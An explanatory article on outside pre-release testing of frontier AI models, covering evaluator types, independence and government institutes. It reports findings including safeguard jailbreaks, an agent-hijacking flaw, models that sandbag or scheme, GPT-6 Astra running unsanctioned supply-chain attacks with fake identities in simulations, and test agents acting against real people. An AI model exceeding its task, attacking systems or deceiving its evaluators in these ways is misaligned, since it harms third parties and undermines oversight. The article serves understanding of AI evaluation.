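# Third-Party Testing of AI Models Before Release

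## What third-party testing is and how it differs from internal red-teaming

In third-party pre-deployment testing, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI model before its public release. The evaluator does not belong to the developer, the company that trains the model and decides on its release. The evaluator gets early access to the model, tests it over some days or weeks, and reports to the developer and sometimes to the public. Evaluators include nonprofits, commercial firms, and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

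An evaluator may test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It may also test how well the protections against misuse hold, or whether the model behaves as its developer intended. Developers also run these kinds of tests themselves. In internal red-teaming, their staff or contractors they direct try to make the model fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

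Most of this effort goes into frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Outside testers need the developer's consent before release, because only the developer has the model, but they may not need it afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It carried out twelve in partnership with the developers and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement.

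### First, second and third parties

The numbering of parties comes from product standards. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the product. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

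ISO also counts an assessment as first-party when an external body does it on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control. An outside red-teaming firm that a developer hires and directs is therefore doing first-party work.

Researchers who study algorithms often define "third-party" differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 analysis of AI audits in the EU, reserves the term for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer and classes all contractors as second-party. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, uses the same labels and treats them as points on a spectrum of independence.

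Under the no-contract definition, hardly any test before release would count as third-party, because evaluators almost always sign an agreement to get access to the model. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as confidential and negotiated case by case. ISO's criterion, control, fits the practice better, because contracts vary in whether they let evaluators choose their questions and publish their answers. The label "third-party" alone doesn't show whether an evaluator had these freedoms.

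Writers on AI usually group government institutes with third parties because they are independent of the developer. Under ISO's definitions, however, the institutes could also be considered second parties, since ISO includes regulators that protect consumers in that category on the grounds that they represent users' interests.

### Testing, audit, verification and certification

Testing is one part of AI assurance, the set of activities that give others justified confidence in an AI system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in 2024, with independent providers making up a fairly small part of it. These companies sell different services under similar names.

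ISO defines **testing** as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It does not require a preset pass mark. One example is METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which examined what the model could do on its own.

**Verification** checks whether a particular claim is true. For example, an outsider might check a company's logs to see whether it used as much computing power to train a model as it said it did. This doesn't show how the model behaves.

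**An audit** checks a developer's conduct or claims against a standard set beforehand. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, examining the company's method and its evidence, including test results and descriptions of its protections. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits of a frontier developer and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

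**Certification** is a formal statement by a third party that something meets specified requirements. A company can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the systems organisations use to manage their AI work. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation, or formal checks, for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certificate covers the company's procedures and does not show what any particular model can do.

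These activities can overlap in one engagement, since an auditor may run tests and a tester may verify a claim. But testing before release mostly produces measurements with no agreed standard to judge them by. The UK government acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, and Brundage and colleagues find that the criteria for "passing" an evaluation often remain implicit. The public therefore learns very little about whether a model is safe when its developer announces that outsiders tested it.

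### What an evaluator works with

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at some point in training. An evaluator may receive an early checkpoint, the final one, or several in turn, and results from one may not hold for the next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose.

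Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that limit what a released model will do. They make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses questions about pathogens doesn't show how well it could answer them. Developers therefore sometimes give testers a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals reduced or removed. To test the safeguards, testers need the version the public will get. They then look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards.

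How far an evaluator can see into the system varies:

- With **black-box access**, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, normally through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.
- **Grey-box access** gives a partial view of what happens in between. This often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer.
- **White-box access** opens up the weights and the model's internal computations.

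Brundage and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, documentation, logs, helpful-only models and the ability to fine-tune.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. Many evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A low score may only mean that the tester gave up early, so evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, a process called elicitation. Results can also be distorted by evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may change its behaviour, or by sandbagging, where it deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "scheming" for models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit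 of unintended goals.

The results may appear in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. A risk report goes further by presenting an evidence-based argument about how much risk the developer's models pose. Two newer roles are the embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months, and the independent verification organisation, a private body that a government designates to assess AI systems, as in the California bill SB 813.

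### Internal, contracted and third-party testing compared

Developers and evaluators do not fully agree on the terms of outside testing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles, including time for the company to fix findings before publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, demands that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators can allow time for fixes and still keep editorial control, provided that the developer cannot use the delay to change or suppress the report.

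The table gives the usual arrangements. Individual contracts differ.

| | Internal red-teaming | Contracted red-teaming | Third-party testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The developer's staff | The developer, through its instructions to the contractor | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with the developer; Constantin reports the areas OpenAI prefers |
| What the tester can see | Potentially everything, including early checkpoints, training data and logs | Whatever the developer supplies for the task | Mostly the model's outputs; sometimes its chain of thought or a helpful-only version |
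| Who pays | The developer | The developer | Governments, donors or the developer; METR takes no compensation but accepts access and free model use |
| Who owns the results | The developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement; the AI Evaluator Forum wants control of the report to stay with the evaluator |
| Who may publish | The developer | The developer, or the contractor with its permission | The evaluator, if the agreement allows it, often after the developer has had time to respond |
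| Who can act on them | The developer, which can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay release | The developer, once the contractor reports | The developer; the evaluator can only advise or, where free to do so, warn the public |

The last row is nearly the same in every column because the developer decides whether to release the model, no matter who tests it, unless a law provides otherwise.

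Internal red-teaming is well suited to finding problems early because insiders usually have a better view of the model. They can test checkpoints during training, and they know what went into that training or can ask colleagues who do. They are also closer to the people who can fix any faults they find. Outside assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues, rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing budget, staff and tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most have also had no access to the developer's live internal systems, which limits what they can learn about how a model interacts with the systems around it.

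A problem with internal red-teaming is that the testers work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. Third-party testers don't have a launch date to meet. Those that work with several developers can also compare them and notice when one company has solved a problem that another hasn't, which no single company's red team can do.

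Contracted red-teaming falls between internal red-teaming and third-party testing. A developer with no virologists on staff can hire some for a month, and it can bring in people who work full-time on breaking safeguards. Contractors add skill and an outside perspective but much less credibility, because the developer sets the task and can decide what happens to the findings.

External evaluators are more useful when they can read a developer's internal results and methods. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that this access could help them expose blind spots in the developer's results and methods, as well as badly set thresholds. This is a reason to treat internal and external testing as complements, and to be sceptical of a developer that offers one in place of the other.

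Independence does not make a test valid, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise among the advantages of outside assessment, but warns that evaluations that measure what their designers intend are still notoriously hard to build.

### The main evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's model-testing body. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Brundage and colleagues cite those tests as examples of deeper access than most evaluators get.

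METR focuses on what models can do autonomously and on the risk that developers lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming by AI models. SecureBio works on biological risks, such as a model helping someone try to produce a dangerous pathogen.

Some third-party testers are commercial firms. Irregular assessed the cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-5, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in attacking safeguards. Large consultancies have also begun to enter the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic asks its evaluators to have expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong and to be independent, which in its view rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate.

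### Origins

The practice took shape with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model, eventually more than fifty. One group came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to other computers without human help. In preliminary experiments, ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at this.

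ARC did not test the version of the model that the public got. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that ARC had received several early versions and could not fine-tune them. The final version had a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and in some cases solved problems better, both improvements in areas that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risks, but it released the model without waiting for those experiments.

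Many people nevertheless took the exercise for an audit, and METR later published a correction. "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude", it wrote, describing both projects as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also said that nobody had formally expected the results to inform the release decision, and that it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It said its main aim was to develop the science of evaluations and to produce procedures that a government, a company's own team or another outside body could use.

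In a June 2023 comment to a US government inquiry on AI accountability, OpenAI presented system cards and red-teaming as current practice but listed independent assessments under open questions. On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The commitments did not specify who those experts would be or how much access they would get.

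Governments then set up their own testing bodies. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States set one up at NIST soon afterwards. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until they were renamed in 2025. In August 2024 the American institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute. CAISI made further agreements with developers in 2026.

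These arrangements made outside testing more regular than it had been in the GPT-4 pilots, but what outsiders tested changed less. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then, a developer may already have been using the model internally for some time.

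## What outside testing is meant to achieve and what it has found

Developers and governments arrange outside tests for several reasons, and how a test should be designed depends largely on the reason for it. For example, a two-week test may be useful for finding faults but do little to reassure the public.

### Purposes

A tester looking for faults works best with inside information about the product's safeguards. The developer needs time to fix what the tester finds, and the tester needs time to attack the repaired version.

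Checking a developer's claims, as METR does when it reviews risk reports, depends more on seeing the company's evidence than on having time to test the model.

Some outside testers have knowledge that the developer lacks and may not be allowed to have. Much of what governments know about nuclear weapons is classified, so a company's staff can't always tell whether a model's answer about them is dangerous. Officials with security clearances can, though they may have to work in secure facilities and keep the results secret. Anthropic worked on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, and described the project as combining the government's knowledge of the subject with the company's technical skill.

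A government that wants to know what AI can do needs measurements of ability, preferably on the same tasks for every developer and with the safeguards off. These tests may turn up nothing for the developer to fix. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI's cyber team had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded. This result measures skill and is useful mainly to people who defend networks.

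Earning public trust requires a published report from someone who was free to criticise. This can conflict with the other purposes of testing. The public can't read the results of a classified test, however good the test is. Testers find faults best when they work closely with the developer for months, but this can make them look less independent.

### Developers' reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their work with the two government institutes in posts on September 12, 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) cites access to governments' national security expertise as one reason for the collaboration. OpenAI also says that outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss, and that their work builds accountability and trust. It wants governments to have hands-on experience of the technology so that the best practices they develop are technically sound.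 The company also has a commercial interest and counts wider adoption of AI among the results of the collaboration.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) puts more weight on expertise. The company believes governments know about cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers are likely to operate. Anthropic also valued having outsiders challenge its assumptions about how much evidence it needed to support its view of the risks.

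### Governments' reasons

The US government's reasons for outside testing are mostly national security and competition. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) traces the work to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, which assigned CAISI to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers. When CAISI announced further agreements in 2026, NIST added that they would encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and the state of international competition.

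UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives Britain's two aims as helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping leading developers make their systems more secure.

Neither government describes these tests as something a model must pass before release. The companies' and governments' reasons for testing overlap most on finding and fixing faults, which has also produced the clearest results.

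### The CAISI and UK AISI agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presents the agreements as an extension of earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies those partnerships as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

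By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of these took place before release. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

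UK AISI, a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. UK AISI and CAISI both attacked the same Anthropic safeguards in 2025, but they did different work at OpenAI. CAISI examined the security of a product that acts on the user's behalf, while UK AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse.

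### Changes during 2026

US testing arrangements have changed considerably since May. A June executive order, EO 14409, created a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities. If a model meets a classified threshold, its developer is asked to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", a group that includes firms running critical infrastructure. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

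CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has no permanent leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

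Britain's access to models before release became uncertain in September. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to selected American organisations without first submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out at about the same time.

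Later that month it became public that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The administration then dropped the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On December 1 UK AISI published its network tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the cyber safeguards disabled, which suggests that OpenAI is still cooperating closely.

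Outside testing can create risks of its own when the models are capable enough. In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. By October 1 it was able to resume most evaluation activity, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

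### What the institutes found in 2025

The best-documented evidence that outsiders add something comes from the two companies' posts of September 2025.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during the user's session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it then built a working demonstration that got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

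CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was not quite a success for testing before release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, but it red-teamed the released version, when people were already using the product.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, improve enforcement of its rules, and retrain the classifiers, which are models that detect harmful content.

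UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off many warnings while developing them. A real attacker would probably have been noticed and banned. But UK AISI had help that no attacker would get, including details of the safeguards' design and protection from being banned. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find.

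Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and used other findings to improve its detection systems. One universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, led the company to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

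Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. NIST and UK AISI published short notices that referred readers to the companies' posts, and neither company compared the findings with what its own red team had already found, so it is hard to say how many of the faults insiders would have caught anyway. Anthropic's redesign is the most persuasive case, since a company is unlikely to rebuild its safeguards over a flaw it already knew about. The ChatGPT Agent flaws are also good evidence, because exploiting them took expertise in both conventional hacking and AI, and OpenAI had already released the product.

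Both companies concluded that long collaborations find more than single tests. Their conclusion fits the evidence, and it weakens the case for doing most outside testing in the last weeks before release.

### Findings from 2026

The most comparable case of 2026 concerns a model's behaviour rather than its safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity exercise. The prompts asked it only to complete the exercise. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model attempted several kinds of unauthorised attack, and did so more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In its supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source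 projects. It ran such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

The exercise was simulated, so no real system was at risk. UK AISI had also turned off OpenAI's filters for blocking such activity to see what the model would attempt without them. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the public version attacks anyone. The rise from earlier models is the more worrying result, and it is harder to fix than the faults of 2025 because a developer can close a gap in a filter quickly but may have to retrain a model to change what it tends to do.

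Repeated testing can also show trends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-deployment tests, several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. This finding is useful to governments even though there is no single product to fix.

### Credibility without oversight

Critics object that voluntary testing can make a developer look supervised when it isn't. The developer decides whether to invite the testers and can release the model no matter what they find. It can still announce that government experts examined the model, and many people will take that as approval.

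Events in 2026 give the objection some support. Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's tests because it was not required to take part. The White House had not published its August testing framework a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think the closer ties could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

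Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism of EO 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch mistakes, which Liu thinks weakens the scheme's credibility.

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that it has made products safer. Without any legal powers, the testers got OpenAI and Anthropic to fix real weaknesses. Cooperation also gave them prototypes and design details that a company might have fought to withhold from a regulator. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra shows that a voluntary tester can publish an unflattering result, although the report appeared more than three weeks after the model's release.

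The reply is convincing about repairs, since the 2025 fixes would have been just as valuable if nobody had announced them. It is much less convincing about public trust. When a developer cites outside testing as a reason to trust its model, the public can check that claim only if the tester publishes what it tested and what it found. Because CAISI no longer publishes, its involvement shows little more than that government experts had a chance to find faults.

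Liu proposes keeping the order's voluntary approach and adding an independent check. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would act as third-party assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. They could catch errors in the government's assessment, but if their work stayed classified, the public would still have to trust the result.

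## Choosing the evaluator and protecting its independence

A developer that wants an outside test usually chooses its own tester. The tester can be a government institute, a nonprofit, a commercial firm or a university, and the choice affects what the test can cover and how much the public should trust the result.

### Types of evaluator

| | Government institutes | Nonprofits | Commercial firms | Academics |
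|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Model testing, plus other agencies' knowledge of weapons and hacking | Model autonomy, scheming and the ways tests go wrong | Attacks on safeguards, and how businesses use AI | Specialist subjects and methods of measurement |
| Security clearance | Available to staff who need it | Only if a government grants it | Only if a government grants it | Only if a government grants it |
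| Staff | Civil servants, with help from other agencies | Small specialist teams | Anything from a start-up to a global consultancy | Small groups with other research and teaching to do |
| Funding | Public budgets | Mostly donations | Fees and investors' money | University salaries and research grants |
| Main pressure | Politicians | Donors, and developers that control access | Clients | Developers that control access |

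Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge and don't need developers' money. But they answer to politicians, who can quickly change an institute's work, as CAISI's experience in 2026 shows. Other countries have institutes too. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

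Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research are small but not necessarily poor. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years.

Commercial firms can probably grow fastest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a deal under which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

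University researchers are harder for a developer to punish because the developer doesn't pay their salaries, though some accept grants or computing credits from AI companies. They mostly study models that are already public, and a two-week test just before a launch is hard to fit around teaching.

### The parts of independence

It helps to break an evaluator's independence into parts that an outsider can check one at a time, because funding is only one of them. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access, and a strong enough contract can make a paid evaluator hard to dismiss.

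The AI Evaluator Forum says in its open letter that, at a minimum, a developer should not own or govern its embedded evaluators or do other significant business with them. Anthropic adds that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Few current arrangements comfortably meet all of these conditions.

Developers select nearly all of the evaluators. OpenAI picked Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the embedded assessments it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also review the nonprofit's staff before they start and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for turning someone down, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has used them to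 keep out a critic. A developer can also favour lenient evaluators without asking anyone to be lenient. As a partial remedy, the forum's letter suggests bringing in several organisations and letting them make their disagreements known.

Evaluators can receive support from developers or their employees without charging a fee. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These gifts were unrestricted, and neither company itself donated, but more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people whose employers it may have to criticise.

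Accenture's case is simpler because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic concedes this isn't ideal and would prefer pooled or government funding. The two companies are also business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to bring Claude to large corporate customers, which seems to conflict with the forum's condition on other business. Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year, so its survival doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the managers who run the partnership may feel more dependent on Anthropic.

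The possibility of a sale to OpenAI weakens the independence of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a start-up's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with any company that might buy them out, even one that owns no shares in the start-up. Goodfire's findings are also meant primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

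An evaluator may also end up checking its own earlier work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes past projects in which Apollo and OpenAI stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developer. The earlier work makes Apollo better at the job, but also gives it a reason to overlook anything it missed the first time.

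People also move between evaluators and developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, who used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A ban on such moves would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. A cooling-off period, a set time that someone must wait between the two jobs, is less restrictive. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include one, along with disclosure of conflicts.

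Social ties are harder to regulate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Readers can be more careful with an evaluator's findings when it discloses such ties, but disclosure doesn't make it any easier for its staff to publish something damaging about a friend.

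Finally, the developer usually decides whether access continues. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the final decision stays within OpenAI. Transluce will also report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which is useful because it makes a refusal embarrassing.

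### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist by Stosz and colleagues. The forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs (Transluce, *Governance*), so the standard is a form of self-regulation.

Requirement 2.3 of AEF-1 obliges an evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations. Transluce designed its own policy to be consistent with this requirement, and its clauses show what compliance can look like:

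- **Funders.** Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits.
- **Developers' money.** It may accept funding from developers and their employees, even as payment for evaluations, but must disclose the share of its revenue that comes from them each year. It must also say when an evaluation was paid for and require the developer to do the same. By November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.
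- **Free resources.** It may take computing credits and similar help, which it discloses in the research that used them.
- **Staff.** People who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report possible conflicts. Nobody may evaluate a developer that they work for or have a significant financial interest in, including through a spouse or dependant.
- **Results.** Each published evaluation states whether Transluce has received money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.
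- **Equity.** Transluce as an organisation holds no shares in AI developers.

Transluce's policy is strict about open payments, and Transluce is unusually frank about its revenue, but the policy's definitions leave some gaps. A donor counts as a "developer employee" only if they worked for a developer when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic last year and kept a large shareholding would not count, and neither would an outside investor. The published 38% could therefore understate how much of Transluce's income comes from people who profit when AI companies do well.

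AEF-1 has drawn similar criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also finds AEF-1 too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. It requires disclosure when a competitor owns part of an evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling one, and it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To show how these gaps could combine, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the developer. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and the evaluator worries that he would lose both the job and any future access if he wrote a critical report.

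Longer waiting periods and wider disclosure could close most of these gaps, but not the one over future access. An evaluator's own policy can't protect it from a developer that doesn't invite it back, so any remedy has to bind the developer.

### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "such as METR" the kind of access an employee has, and cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR lacks both the independence and the staff for such a role, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

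Gyges questions METR's independence, starting from METR's own statement about social ties. He writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally have to step aside, and that METR's staff might well fail that test. He also objects to the free model use, which he values at millions of dollars.

The funding argument is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but points out that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. He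 suspects the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it.

He also argues that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR couldn't even keep a record of everything the company does. His last argument is that METR lacks the legal authority bank supervisors have, so Anthropic can ask it to leave.

METR's defenders can point first to what it has published since as evidence that it doesn't only want to please its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

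The disagreement did not overturn the main conclusion about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. A better test of METR's independence would be a finding that gave Anthropic a strong reason to delay a release.

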